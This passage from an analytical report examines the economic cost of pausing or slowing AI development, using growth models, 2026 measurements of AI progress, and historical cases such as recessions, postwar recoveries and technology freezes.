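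Bottlenecks are a more serious problem for hyperbolic growth. If AI speeds up nine tenths of a process without limit but leaves the last tenth unchanged, the whole process becomes at most ten times faster. That rules out a singularity, but Ord notes that a tenfold speed-up would still give us a decade of progress every year. Thorstad also expects physical limits to slow improvements in hardware, since the smallest transistors are only about ten times as wide as an atom.

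He also argues that exponentially more computing power has brought only linear gains in performance, for example in chess ratings. But chess ratings are logarithmic. As Ord explains, when a program's rating rises linearly, its odds of beating a fixed opponent rise exponentially, so whether progress looks linear or exponential depends on the scale. Thorstad wrote that nobody had yet supplied a plausible measure that showed consistent exponential gains. In 2025, METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, published one based on the length of the tasks that AI can complete, which has been growing exponentially or possibly faster.

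### What the measurements of 2026 show

In *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026), the research group Epoch AI compared eight kinds of curve, including a hyperbola, on four measures of AI progress. It fitted each curve to early data and checked how well the curve predicted the results of later models. Progress clearly accelerated on three of the four measures. Two separate straight lines predicted best overall, one for ordinary models and one about two to three times as steep for reasoning models, which work through a problem before answering. Several other accelerating curves did almost as well. The three measures that accelerated concentrate on programming and mathematics, where computers can check the answers and companies can easily train for improvement.

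A more dramatic result came in November, when OpenAI published the pretraining loss of its models. Pretraining loss measures how badly a model predicts unfamiliar text after the first stage of training. Cotra, Denain and Cunningham (2026) analyzed 13 of these models for METR in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*. They found that the loss fell by about 0.022 a year until February 2026 and by 0.156 a year after that, about seven times as fast.

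That doesn't mean AI's abilities are improving seven times as fast, because pretraining loss leaves out reinforcement learning, the later stage in which models learn to solve problems by trial and error, as Anthropic's chief science officer explains in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan 2026). *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* (Lorica 2026) reports that OpenAI's models GPT-4o and o3 had about the same loss but scored 127 and 149 on an index of capabilities. AI therefore improved a lot in the years when the loss hardly moved. Two broader capability indexes don't show the break at all, according to *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026), from the Swedish news site Techkoll. METR has suggested that loss and capability measures may diverge because models vary in how much they gain from writing longer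 answers.

The sudden change might also have come from delayed work by human researchers arriving all at once. *gw's Shortform* (2026), a LessWrong post, argues that OpenAI had failed to scale up pretraining for two years and then solved the problem. OpenAI's Greg Brockman said that a model from around March 2026 combined two years of research. Ord has suggested that the graph's shape might come from how OpenAI took its measurements, though Mowshowitz (2026) doubts this in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*.

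METR also examined Anthropic from the inside for its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). It found that the company's AI capabilities were advancing about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025 (plausible range 1.3 to 3 times), and that AI's contribution to research probably explained most of the speed-up. In *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, Mowshowitz (2026) took this as a sign that fully self-improving AI might be less than a year away. METR discloses that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, so outsiders can't check the finding properly.

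In a comment on *nostalgebraist's Shortform*, the blogger nostalgebraist offers another explanation, that Anthropic may have reached the gains from reasoning models later than OpenAI did. OpenAI's progress roughly doubled in speed in 2024, when it introduced reasoning models, and Anthropic's did the same in late 2025. Each company then continued at a steady pace. If AI's help with research were making progress hyperbolic, each company should keep speeding up.

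In October, Google DeepMind reported that its internal index of capabilities was rising at a steady rate even though AI wrote most of its code (Decrypt, *Google Says AI Isn't Building Itself Yet*, 2026). But in late November its chief, Koray Kavukcuoglu, called AI's help in building its successors a major factor in the lab's recent gains (The News International, *Google DeepMind chief credits AI betterment for faster Gemini releases*, 2026). Both statements could be true, since AI might be making up for other sources of progress that are becoming harder to find.

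These measurements are good evidence that AI progress has sped up, and some evidence that AI itself is partly responsible. They don't yet show hyperbolic growth, which would require the pace to keep increasing as AI improves. So far, most of the data fit a single change from a slower trend to a faster one. Ord suggests requiring companies to report how long each round of improvement takes, which would be more informative about a possible singularity than another test score.

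### From AI capability to output

Even if AI capability grew hyperbolically, output might not. *Economic Growth under Transformative AI* (2023), a review of the theory by Philip Trammell and Anton Korinek, finds that growth would rise dramatically if machines could do all the work of production, including building more machines. Automating research would speed up this rise but might not cause it alone.

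In *Are We Approaching an Economic Singularity?* (2021), the economist William Nordhaus looked for early signs of a singularity in economic statistics. If computers were about to become the main source of growth, productivity should be speeding up, and the share of income going to owners of capital should be rising toward 100 percent. Most of his tests were negative. Capital's share had been rising, but so slowly that a singularity would still be about a century away. The data end before today's AI systems, so the results are little guide to what those systems will do, but the same tests could show whether they have begun to change the economy.

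Economists' forecasts differ enormously. In *The Simple Macroeconomics of AI* (2024), Daron Acemoglu estimated that AI would raise productivity by at most 0.66 percent over ten years, based on the tasks AI could do profitably at the time. Today's systems can do far more. The estimates used earlier in this report range from Wachter and Wachter's 5 percent of output by 2030 to Growiec and Prettner's growth of 20 to 30 percent a year. The forecasts differ mainly in how much of the economy's work they assume AI will take over, and we can't infer that from a year of faster progress on programming and mathematics tests.

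### What this means for the cost of a delay

The best historical case for hyperbolic growth is population before about 1970. When population left the curve, the singular date, at which the curve would reach infinity, was still 57 years away, and a one-year delay would have lowered the curve by only 1.7 percent. The alarming losses from a delay come in the last few years or even minutes before the singular date, and no historical data cover that part of the curve.

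Ord's sequence of stages seems a better guide to the future than a hyperbola that goes to infinity. Suppose output grows by 3 percent a year for five years, and growth then climbs steadily to 30 percent by year 15. Growth stays at 30 percent until output is 100 times today's level, shortly after year 24, and then stops. A one-year delay at first leaves output 3 percent lower. The gap widens to 26 percent while growth is fastest and disappears once the delayed economy also reaches the ceiling. On the 20-year hyperbola with the same ceiling, the gap briefly reaches 83 percent.

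At a discount rate of 2 percent, the delay costs about 64 years of present output on this path. This is close to the earlier results for the logistic path and the hyperbola with the same ceiling, so the cost depends little on whether growth on the way to a ceiling is hyperbolic. If the acceleration began 20 years later, the cost would fall to about 45 years of present output.

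## When a slowdown really moves the whole path

All the costs calculated so far assume that a one-year delay leaves the economy exactly one year behind and changes nothing else. That is true only under a strict condition that most real slowdowns would not meet, so the economy could end up less or more than a year behind.

### The exact condition

A slowdown moves the whole path of economic growth later without changing its shape if growth depends only on the current state of the economy, not on the date, and if the slowdown freezes every part of that state. The state includes everything that affects later growth, such as technology, machines, computing power and people's skills.

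A paused film meets both requirements. The next scene is the same whatever time it is, and nothing moves during the pause, so a ten-minute pause makes every later scene ten minutes late. But someone who leaves a live football match for ten minutes misses part of it, because the players carry on.

The proof takes only a few lines. Call the state x, and suppose that it changes at a speed that depends only on x:

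dx/dt = f(x)

The original path is x(t), and it starts at x(0). The delayed economy stays at x(0) until date d and then follows the same rule. We want to show that its path is x(t − d). That path is at x(0) on date d, as it should be, and afterwards its speed is

x′(t − d) = f(x(t − d))

so it obeys the rule at every later date. If f is smooth, only one path can start from a given state and obey the rule, so this must be the path the delayed economy takes. Output depends on the state, so every level of output also arrives d years late.

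The exponential, logistic and hyperbolic paths all pass the first part of this test, because growth on each depends only on the current level of output. If growth also depends on the date, the rule becomes f(x, t) and the proof fails, because the delayed economy could repeat its old path only by growing at the rate the rule gives for a date d years earlier.

An apparent effect of the date often comes from a part of the state that the slowdown didn't freeze. Better chips, for example, come from factories and engineers, though to an AI lab they may seem to arrive just because time passes. If a slowdown stopped the factories and engineers too, the lab would again be exactly d years behind.

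### Running at part speed

Many proposals would slow AI instead of stopping it. Suppose everything runs at a fraction s of its normal speed for D years. The state at date t is then x(st), because this path moves at the speed

s × x′(st) = s × f(x(st))

When the slowdown ends, the economy has reached the point that it would otherwise have reached after sD years. From then on it is behind by

D − sD = (1 − s)D

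years. Five years at 80 percent of normal speed therefore cause the same shift as a one-year stop. If the speed varies, we can add up the lost time, so six months of standing still followed by a year at half speed also make a one-year shift.

Two slowdowns that cause the same shift don't cost exactly the same if the lag builds up sooner in one than in the other. On the path that grows by 5 percent a year from 100, output is still 100 after a one-year stop but 102.5 after the first of two years at half speed. By the end of the second year, both economies are at 105.1. If the speed never returns to normal, the lag keeps growing, and the result is what Ord would call a lasting slow-down instead of a delay.

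The fraction s refers to the speed of progress, which may fall by less than the resources going into it. If research speed rises with the square root of computing power, a lab that halves its computing power for research works at 71 percent of its former speed. If nothing else was growing, a year of this would put it three and a half months behind, rather than six. The lab would have to give up three quarters of its computing power for research to slow to half speed.

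### When computing power keeps growing

Gan's model of an AI lab shows how much difference it makes if something keeps growing during a pause. The model covers the transition from AI that fully automates software engineering to AI that beats top human experts at nearly all cognitive tasks. At full speed this takes 18 months. The lab's computing power, C, quadruples every year whatever the lab does. The lab spends a share q of it on capability research, and capability, A, rises at the speed

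dA/dt = φ(A) × √(q × C(t))

The factor φ(A) measures how much research speeds up as models improve, and it grows tenfold by the end of the transition. The square root corresponds to an elasticity of one half, so quadrupling the computing power for research only doubles the speed of research. Because that computing power, C, depends on the date, a pause in research alone doesn't move the whole path later without changing its shape.

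To find the delay it does cause, we can divide by φ(A) and add up over time:

∫ dA/φ(A) = ∫ √(q × C(t)) dt

The left side depends only on how far capability has risen, and the right side is the total research effort so far. Each level of capability therefore takes a fixed amount of total effort, no matter when the lab supplies it. Gan (2026), in *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute*, calls this relationship the "research clock" because it measures progress in accumulated effort instead of months.

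Let k be the rate at which research effort grows, and M the length of the transition at full speed. Leaving out constants that cancel, total effort by month t is e^(kt) − 1 at full speed, so the lab needs e^(kM) − 1 to finish. A lab that pauses for the first d months has supplied only e^(kt) − e^(kd) by month t. It finishes when

e^(kt) − e^(kd) = e^(kM) − 1

Solving for t and subtracting M gives the delay of the endpoint:

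delay = (1/k) × ln(1 + (e^(kd) − 1) × e^(−kM))

Each year, computing power quadruples and research effort therefore doubles. For a 12-month pause, e^(kd) is 2, and for an 18-month transition, e^(kM) is 2.83. The delay is 5.2 months, the same as in Gan's appendix.

The delay is less than half as long as the pause because the lab skips the year in which it has the least computing power. When it resumes, it works twice as fast as it would have at the same stage without the pause, and it finishes the transition in 11.2 months instead of 18. Earlier levels of capability are later than the endpoint:

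| Month at full speed | Month after a 12-month pause | Delay in months |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 12.0 | 12.0 |
| 6 | 15.3 | 9.3 |
| 12 | 19.0 | 7.0 |
| 18 | 23.2 | 5.2 |

The later rows matter most to the cost of a slowdown if the large gains in output come from the most capable systems. In the earlier example where AI raises output from 1 to 100, a one-year delay costs about 66 years of present output. If a 12-month pause delayed those gains by only 5.2 months, it would cost about 29 years.

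The longer the pause, the more abrupt the transition that follows. A two-year pause delays the endpoint by 12.5 months, and the transition then takes 6.5 months. A five-year pause delays the endpoint by 43 months, and the lab then completes the whole transition in less than a month.

A lower research share has a similar effect. If the lab halves its research share for the whole transition instead of pausing, it finishes 4.1 months late. Without growth in computing power, it would finish 7.5 months late. This matches the rule for partial slowdowns, by which 25.5 months at 71 percent of normal speed delay the path by 7.5 months.

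Gan describes the scenario's numbers as "judgments, not estimates". The 18 months come from a worked example by Lifland and colleagues, and the elasticity of one half is Gan's own assumption. The other forecasts that Gan cites put the median length of the transition at 9 to 18 months, but they allow a one-in-ten chance that it takes longer than somewhere between 3.6 and 15.5 years. The delay from a 12-month pause at the start depends heavily on both inputs:

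| Research effort doubles every | Delay in an 18-month transition | Delay in a 36-month transition |
|---|---|---|
| 6 months | 2.8 months | 0.4 months |
| 12 months | 5.2 months | 2.0 months |
| 24 months | 7.6 months | 4.7 months |
| Never | 12 months | 12 months |

Only the last row is a pure shift.

### The replay identity

A lab whose computing power keeps growing can still repeat its original path exactly if it gives up the advantage of having more. Suppose it starts d months late and lowers its research share from q to q × e^(−Gd), where G is the growth rate of computing power. When it is u months into the transition, its computing power for research is

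q × e^(−Gd) × C(d + u) = q × C(u)

The late lab has what the full-speed lab had at the same stage, so both advance at the same speed from the same level of capability. The late lab therefore reaches every later level exactly d months after the full-speed lab, a result called the replay identity.

This is why the lab in the earlier example, which started a year late, needed only one eighth instead of half of its computing power for capability research. A lab that starts six months late needs a quarter, and one that starts two years late needs about 3 percent. These labs can use the rest for safety research or for customers.

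To turn a research pause into a pure shift, someone would have to enforce the lower share until the transition is over. A regulator could also get an exact shift by stopping the growth of computing power during the pause, which is how Gan models one of the scenario's safety regimes.

### What customers lose

Gan compares policies in which the lab first devotes all computing power to safety research for a period, then repeats the full-speed path with the lower research share. To measure what customers lose, Gan takes the square root of the quality of the models multiplied by the computing power that serves customers, and discounts the result at 3 percent a year. Quality rises tenfold during the transition. The losses below are losses in this index of the value of AI services, not in GDP.

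| Policy | Loss over two years | Loss over five years | Risk of losing control of AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full speed | 0% | 0% | 75% |
| 12 months of safety research, then all spare computing power to safety | 100% | 13% | 2% |
| 12 months of safety research, then the usual 5% to safety | 51% | 4.7% | 9% |
| 7.5 months of safety research, then 40% to safety | 52% | 4.1% | 8% |

The risks are for the main case, in which safety research is as productive as Gan's reading of the AI Futures Project's judgments implies. The earlier figure of 8 percent for the second policy was for a case with less productive research.

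The two-year losses are severe because customers get nothing during the first phase, and under the second policy they get nothing until month 30. The five-year losses look small partly because the value of services roughly doubles every year. This makes the five-year total almost 14 times the two-year total. The five-year losses also depend on how soon the transition ends. If the transition took 36 months at full speed, customers would lose 43 percent of five years of services under the second policy instead of 13 percent.

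Capability follows its old path exactly, but services don't. A lab that starts a year late finishes in month 30, with the same capability and computing power as the full-speed lab on that date. Customers of both labs get the same services from then on, so the loss stops growing. If the lab's computing power had also stopped growing for a year, its customers would have stayed a year behind. On Gan's formula, they would lose about 53 percent of the value of five years of services, even if they kept their usual share of computing power during the pause. That is about eleven times the loss under the third policy, although capability arrives a year late in both cases.

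A pause can therefore delay AI capability by a full year while delaying some of its benefits by less. The delay in benefits matters more for the economic cost.

A lab can also do more safety research without delaying capability, by taking computing power from customers and leaving capability research alone. Gan finds that this lowers the risk from 75 to 51 percent if customers give up 11.5 percent of the services they would have received during the transition and the lab does more of the extra safety work early. Over five years, that loss is less than 0.4 percent of the value of services. Slowing capability research makes customers wait longer both for better models and for the computing power that the lab no longer needs for research once the transition is over.

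### Other departures from a pure shift

Growing computing power makes a pause cheaper than a pure shift of the same length. Other departures work in both directions:

| Departure | Cost compared with a pure shift |
|---|---|
| Computing power or other inputs keep growing | Lower |
| Companies stop building chips and data centers | About the same, or higher if building stays slow |
| Existing AI keeps spreading | Lower |
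| Only one country halts | Lower for the world |
| Research effort shrinks | Higher |
| The slowdown changes the destination | Lower or higher |

Gan assumes that a pause doesn't affect how much computing power companies build. This is plausible for a short pause, since Anthropic has reported buying most of its computing power under multi-year commitments. But Gan accepts that a lab with no use for its computing power would eventually build less.

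In Gan's model, a pause in construction delays the endpoint more than a pause in research does. If computing power stopped growing for the first year but research continued, the endpoint would come 7.1 months late, compared with 5.2 months if only research stopped that year. If both stopped, it would come 12 months late. If builders then needed time to get back to their old pace, the delay would be longer than the pause.

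Whitfill, Snodin and Becker (2025), in *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns*, argue for an even closer link. They study METR's measure of the length of tasks that AI can complete. In their model, completing longer tasks requires better algorithms and more computing power for training, and finding better algorithms takes computing power for experiments. Task length and the computing power used for research both grew at steady rates from 2019 to 2025. They conclude that the two growth rates are proportional, so halving the growth rate of computing power would halve the growth rate of task length.

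By this rule, if computing power stopped growing for a year and then returned to its old growth rate, AI would reach every later task length exactly a year later. The rule leaves out an adjustment period, though. In their equations, algorithms would keep improving for some time after computing power stopped growing, so the real delay might be shorter.

If growth stays lower, the delay gets longer with each milestone. Whitfill and colleagues apply the rule to OpenAI's spending forecast, in which computing power grows more slowly from about 2028. AI that can complete a month-long task half the time would then arrive in 2033 instead of 2029, and AI that can do so 80 percent of the time would arrive seven years later than it otherwise would.

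The evidence for the rule is suggestive but limited. Across two families of models, each using the same algorithms at different sizes, one common slope explains about 91 percent of the variation in task length, but the relationship flattens somewhat for the largest models. The rule also assumes that computing power is what limits research. If AI researchers could improve algorithms quickly without more computing power, capability could grow fast even while construction was stopped.

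**Existing AI keeps spreading.** Most pause proposals would let companies keep using the models they already have. Suppose an economy grows by 5 percent a year, and one point of that comes from companies finding new uses for existing models. If all other growth stopped for a year, the economy would still grow by 1 percent, a fifth of its normal rate, so it would end up 0.8 years behind instead of a full year. If companies ran out of new uses before the pause ended, the delay would be closer to a full year.

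Even if a lab refuses to release a model, people may get a similar one through theft, a foreign release or a middleman. At the rates assumed in Commey's baseline case, about half of ordinary defenders and 61 percent of sophisticated attackers would have an adequate substitute within a year. The estimate concerns a single model, but it suggests that a ban on releasing new models would restrict access to their capabilities less than it appears to.

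If only the United States halted AI development, other countries would carry on, so the world would lose less than under a global halt. How much less depends on whether those countries can advance without copying the United States.

*Agreements Have a Clock* (Gan, 2026) models a follower that is six months behind the leader and initially gets about 81 percent of its progress from knowledge that spreads from the leader. Each month, copying closes about 11 percent of the remaining gap. If the leader halts, the follower has less and less left to copy, so it takes 12 months to catch up instead of six. During those 12 months, the world's most advanced AI gets no better, just as in a global halt, although the follower's own AI improves. If the leader stays halted after that, the follower moves ahead at only about 13 percent of the speed the leader could have managed from the same level on the same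 date.

In this scenario, a long halt by the leader would therefore hold back the world's most advanced AI almost as much as a global halt. This depends on the follower being weak, because a follower with as much computing power as the leader would catch up in 4.4 months and could then continue much faster.

If both countries halted, the pause would be closer to a real freeze, but it might not last. As computing power grows, either side could advance faster if it secretly broke the agreement. The follower would need 12 months to catch up at the start of the pause, 8.6 after a year and 5.7 after two years, so each country would have less time to detect cheating and respond. In Gan's example, cooperation stops being worth the cost of monitoring after 18.9 months, or after 31.8 if monitoring costs half as much. The payoffs are assumed, so these dates are only illustrations, but a pause planned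 for five years could end much sooner and cause a shorter delay.

A pause could also leave AI research weaker than before, if researchers changed careers or investors put their money elsewhere. The economy would then fall behind by more than the length of the pause. When Whitfill and colleagues add human researchers to their model in an appendix, task length grows more slowly if the number of researchers does.

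The extra delay would be small if the effort recovered. Suppose a lab restarts with a fifth less research effort. If research speed rises with the square root of effort, the lab works at 89 percent of its normal speed. If it rebuilds steadily over a year, it loses less than another month. If it never rebuilds, it falls about 1.3 months further behind every year. Past interruptions are better evidence than any of these models of how quickly labs recover from such losses.

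A slowdown could change the long-run outcome as well as delay it. If people used the extra time to prevent a disaster or build better institutions, the benefit would offset the cost of waiting. But a slowdown could also lead to a worse future, for example if a less careful country took the lead.

The extra computing power that shortens the delay can also change the risk. Gan finds that a 12-month pause at the start lowers the risk by 4.7 percentage points even in a version of the scenario where safety research achieves nothing. The lab waits while its models are relatively safe, then passes through the more dangerous levels faster, which leaves less time for something to go wrong at each one. A pause that begins in month 15, when the models are already dangerous, raises the risk by 7.7 points.

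The benefit of the early pause depends on assuming that each step forward is equally dangerous at any speed. If a faster transition made each step more dangerous, the risk could rise instead. The AI Futures Project warns that computing power left unused under an international agreement could lead to a very fast transition once the agreement ended.

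## What past interruptions did to later output

Depressions, wars and financial crises have often interrupted economic growth. Their aftermath is a rough test of whether an economy returns to its old path, follows it with a delay or keeps falling further behind.

The three outcomes are easiest to tell apart on a chart of the logarithm of output, where steady growth is a straight line. An interruption makes the line dip. Growth may then be faster than usual for some years, until the line returns to the path it would have followed without the interruption. If growth only returns to its usual rate, the line runs below that path and parallel to it. If growth stays slower, the gap keeps widening.

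The gap between parallel lines is a permanent loss of output if we measure it vertically and a delay if we measure it horizontally. The two are identical on an exponential path, so we can't determine from output data which one a crisis caused.

A return to the earlier peak in output, which people often call a recovery, is a low bar because output tends to grow anyway. *The shape of business cycles* (2023), a study of recessions in many countries, points out that all but the shortest expansions make up the output lost in the recession before. If an economy that had been growing steadily takes eight years to regain its old peak, it is then eight years behind its earlier path.

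### The Great Depression

The United States is the best-known case of a return to the old path. Jones (2026) notes in *A.I. and Our Economic Future* that U.S. growth has stayed at roughly 2 percent a year for 150 years. The Great Depression is the most obvious interruption. Jones (2015) reports in *The Facts of Economic Growth* that income per person fell by nearly 20 percent in four years, but was passing its earlier peak by 1939.

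In 1939 the economy was still about ten years behind, or 18 percent below a path that rises by 2 percent a year. Steindl's *What Ended the Great Depression?* also puts it well below trend, with industrial production no higher than a decade earlier. The gap closed in the 1940s, when the government was spending heavily on the war. We don't know how long the economy would have taken to catch up without that spending.

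Jones (1995) tested how much the Depression mattered in the long run by fitting a straight line to the logarithm of US income per person from 1880 to 1929 and extending it to 1987. The prediction was about 5 percent off. But the match depends on the data and the dates. In the 2015 paper, growth averages 1.76 percent a year from 1870 to 1929 and 2.23 percent from 1929 to 2007. If growth had continued at the earlier rate, income per person in 2007 would have been about 30 percent lower than it was. By this measure, income ended up well above its old path, and it might have been even higher without the Depression.

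Technology kept advancing during the Depression. The economic historian Alexander Field has called the 1930s the most technologically progressive decade of the twentieth century for the American economy. Companies had better methods than in 1929, along with idle workers and factories, so output could rise quickly once demand returned.

### Germany and Japan after the war

Maddison estimates that income per person fell by more than half in Germany between 1944 and 1946, and by about half in Japan between 1943 and 1945. Both countries had regained their wartime peaks by about 1956. From 1950 to 1973, income per person grew by about 5 percent a year in West Germany and 8 percent in Japan, compared with 2.5 percent in the United States.

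The war had destroyed machines, buildings and railways, but many of the people who knew how to build and run them survived. Both countries could also adopt technology that American companies had developed in the meantime. Japan was still catching up with the United States, which helps explain why it kept growing so fast long after it had made up its wartime losses.

That kind of recovery depends on copying a leader, as in Gan's model, where a country that is behind in AI closes part of the gap every month. A country that paused AI development while others continued could later catch up in the same way, but if every country paused, there would be no leader to copy.

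### Crises with lasting losses

Financial crises destroy no factories, but output usually doesn't bounce back from them. Cerra and Saxena (2008), in *Growth Dynamics*, compared output after financial and political crises with a baseline for each country. They found no significant rebound after financial crises, even many years later. Cerra, Fatás and Saxena (2023), in *Hysteresis and Business Cycles*, report the average losses in that sample of 190 countries. The delays in the table are conversions of those losses:

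| Type of crisis | Lasting loss of output | Delay at 2% growth | Delay at 4% growth |
|---|---|---|---|
| Balance of payments | 5% | 2.6 years | 1.3 years |
| Banking | 10% | 5.3 years | 2.6 years |
| Both at once | 15% | 8.1 years | 4.1 years |

Output partly rebounded after civil wars. But Mueller (2012), in a comment on *Growth Dynamics*, found that the paper's coding of civil wars misrepresented their effect. With the coding corrected, the average civil war reduced output by 18 percent, more than any other crisis in the study.

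Reinhart and Rogoff (2014), in *Recovery from Financial Crises*, measured how long income per person took to regain its earlier level in 100 major banking crises. The average was about eight years and the median six and a half. Some of that lag may come from a high starting point, since a boom often comes before a banking crisis and lifts output above a sustainable level.

The crisis of 2008 is the best-documented recent case. Laurence Ball compared estimates of what 23 economies could produce with the path forecasters expected in 2007 and, according to Cerra and colleagues, found an average loss of 8.4 percent. In the hardest-hit countries, growth was also slower, so the gap was still widening when Ball wrote in 2014. *Firm Heterogeneity, Market Power and Macroeconomic Fragility* (2022) reports that US income per person in early 2019 was 14.2 percent below its 1985–2007 trend. At 2 percent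 annual growth, that is a delay of seven or eight years.

The crisis may not have caused all of that gap. The economist John Fernald and colleagues found that US productivity growth had slowed before 2008, so income would probably have fallen below the old trend anyway. Cerra and colleagues accept that one crisis in one country can't settle the question, but they doubt that an earlier slowdown explains the similar losses in so many other rich countries.

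*The shape of business cycles* compares two forecasts of output for the same year, which avoids extending an old trend. Forecasters make the first at the peak, five years ahead, and the second three years later, after the recession has come. If recessions had no lasting effect, the two should agree on average. But the later forecast is often lower, sometimes by almost the full fall in output. A weakness of this method is that the first forecast may have been too high. Cerra and Saxena found strong evidence of excessive optimism about growth before financial crises.

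### Why some losses last

A recession can do lasting damage if it interrupts whatever makes the economy grow. Companies tend to spend less on research when business is bad, and the discoveries they would have made come later or never. One study that Cerra and colleagues describe found that companies with weak finances before 2008 cut back on innovation more than others and applied for fewer patents. Their productivity grew more slowly for years afterwards, a difference that accounted for about a third of the slowdown in productivity growth within firms.

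A recession can also cause lasting losses because fewer people work afterward, even if technology is as good as it would have been. *Estimating Hysteresis Effects* (Furlanetto, Lepetit and colleagues, 2025) studies recessions in which a fall in demand had permanent effects. Employment and investment stayed lower, but output per worker hardly changed. Some people had been unemployed for a long time or had stopped looking for work, and the least productive workers were the worst affected.

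Fatás found that countries that grow faster tend to suffer more persistent losses from shocks, which is closer to the question of an AI slowdown. We would expect this if growth stops during a recession and then resumes at its normal rate, because missing a year of growth lowers later output more when growth is normally faster. The evidence is indirect, though, and fast-growing countries may differ in other ways that make their losses last.

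### Do shocks to output fade?

Economists have argued since the early 1980s about whether output eventually returns to a fixed trend. In a simple model, a fixed share of the gap between output and its trend remains from one year to the next. If that share is 95 percent, closing half the gap takes 13 or 14 years. If it is 99 percent, closing half the gap takes 69 years. If it is 100 percent, the gap never closes, and statisticians say that output has a "unit root".

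Research in the 1980s suggested that shocks to output were permanent. In 1982 Charles Nelson and Charles Plosser tested 14 long US economic series and could not rule out a unit root in 13 of them. Five years later, John Campbell and Gregory Mankiw found that when output was 1 percent higher or lower than expected, the best forecast of output in the distant future moved by more than 1 percent in the same direction.

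Later work weakened this conclusion, as Cerra and colleagues explain. Failing to rule out a unit root doesn't prove that there is one, and these tests often can't distinguish a gap that never closes from one that closes very slowly. John Cochrane instead compared how much growth varies over long periods with how much it varies from year to year. In a simple case, the ratio is 1 if all shocks are permanent, because their effects accumulate, and close to 0 if they all fade. Cochrane's estimate for the United States was about a third. But when Timothy Cogley applied the method to nine OECD countries for 1871 to 1985, the average was 1.16.

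Several studies found that US output bounces back strongly after recessions, but this seems to be unusual, since the same bounce was very small in other countries. Olivier Blanchard and colleagues studied 122 recessions in 23 rich countries and found that about 70 percent left output persistently below its earlier trend.

A very slow recovery from an interruption costs nearly as much as no recovery, so it matters little whether exactly 100 percent of the initial loss persists. Suppose a crisis cuts output by 10 percent in an economy that normally grows by 2 percent a year. At a discount rate of 5 percent, the total loss is 3.3 years of present output if the gap never closes, 2.5 years if it shrinks by 1 percent a year and 1.2 years if it shrinks by 5 percent a year.

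### Technologies that governments held back

In most of these cases, technology itself kept advancing. In a few others, governments held back a particular technology and later let it resume, with very different results.

In September 1948, the US Federal Communications Commission stopped licensing new television stations while it worked out how to keep them from interfering with one another. It expected the freeze to take about six months, but it lasted three and a half years. The hundred or so stations that already had permission could still broadcast, and the share of homes with a television rose from about 2 percent to about a third during the freeze. Denver and Portland, Oregon, had no station until 1952. Yet by 1960 almost nine in ten American homes had a television, so the freeze had little lasting effect on ownership. The effect faded because ownership can't exceed 100 percent of homes,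 and delayed growth catches up as it nears a limit.

Genetically modified soybeans in Brazil followed a similar pattern. American farmers began planting them in 1996. Brazilian regulators approved them in 1998, but a court blocked the decision, and the government didn't fully legalize them until 2005. Many farmers in the south planted smuggled seeds from Argentina in the meantime. Modified varieties covered more than 90 percent of soybean land in the United States by 2007 and in Brazil about six years later.

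The European Union stopped approving new genetically modified crops in 1998 and started again in 2004, but adoption never caught up. European farmers still grow only one modified crop, a type of maize, and account for less than 0.1% of the land planted with modified crops worldwide. Public opposition continued after the freeze ended, and many governments kept their own bans.

Nuclear power in the United States fell even further behind its expected path. In the early 1970s, officials expected about 1,000 reactors by 2000, but only about 100 were running that year. Orders had begun to decline before the Three Mile Island accident of 1979, partly because electricity demand was growing more slowly and construction costs were rising, so safety rules weren't the only cause. Regulators approved no new reactor construction between 1978 and 2012. When building resumed in Georgia, the industry had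 lost much of its experience, and the two reactors opened about seven years late at more than twice the planned cost.

Even existing technology can be slow to return after an interruption. Japan had 54 nuclear reactors before the Fukushima accident of 2011 and shut all of them down over the next few years. By the end of 2024, only 14 had restarted, and more than 20 had closed permanently.

These cases are too few to show how often adoption catches up. Catching up also doesn't recover the gains missed during the delay. Brazilian farmers eventually used genetically modified soybeans as widely as American farmers did, but they didn't get back whatever they could have gained while they were behind.

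### How far this applies to AI

An AI slowdown would do nearly the opposite of what a depression or a war does. It would leave workers, factories and customers in place but delay new technology. America's recovery from the Depression is therefore weak evidence that output would bounce back after a slowdown. In the 1940s, the economy could draw on ten years of inventions that it hadn't fully used. After an AI slowdown, there might be much less to catch up on, unless computing power or other research had kept growing.

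The steady American growth rate may also depend on a steady supply of new technologies. In *AI and Economic Growth*, a talk for the San Francisco Fed, Jones (2025) suggested that ideas are getting harder to find, so the economy may have needed electricity, then semiconductors, then the internet just to keep growing by 2 percent a year. AI could be next. If so, holding it back could push growth below 2 percent, and there would be no reason to expect the economy to return to its earlier trend by itself. The effect might be slow to appear, since major technologies have usually taken decades to spread.

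Even a fairly large effect would be hard to see in historical data. If a past event had delayed every new technology by a year, US income per person would have been only about 2 percent below its path. Ordinary recessions and booms can easily hide a gap that small, so the steady trend in income doesn't show that such delays never happened or that the economy made up for them.

The evidence on research and skills is more relevant to AI. Companies that cut back on innovation after 2008 had slower productivity growth for years, and the American nuclear industry struggled to resume building reactors after a long break. An AI pause could do similar damage if laboratories closed or researchers moved to other work. If laboratories stayed open and their researchers worked on safety, as many proposals intend, these cases would be a poorer guide.
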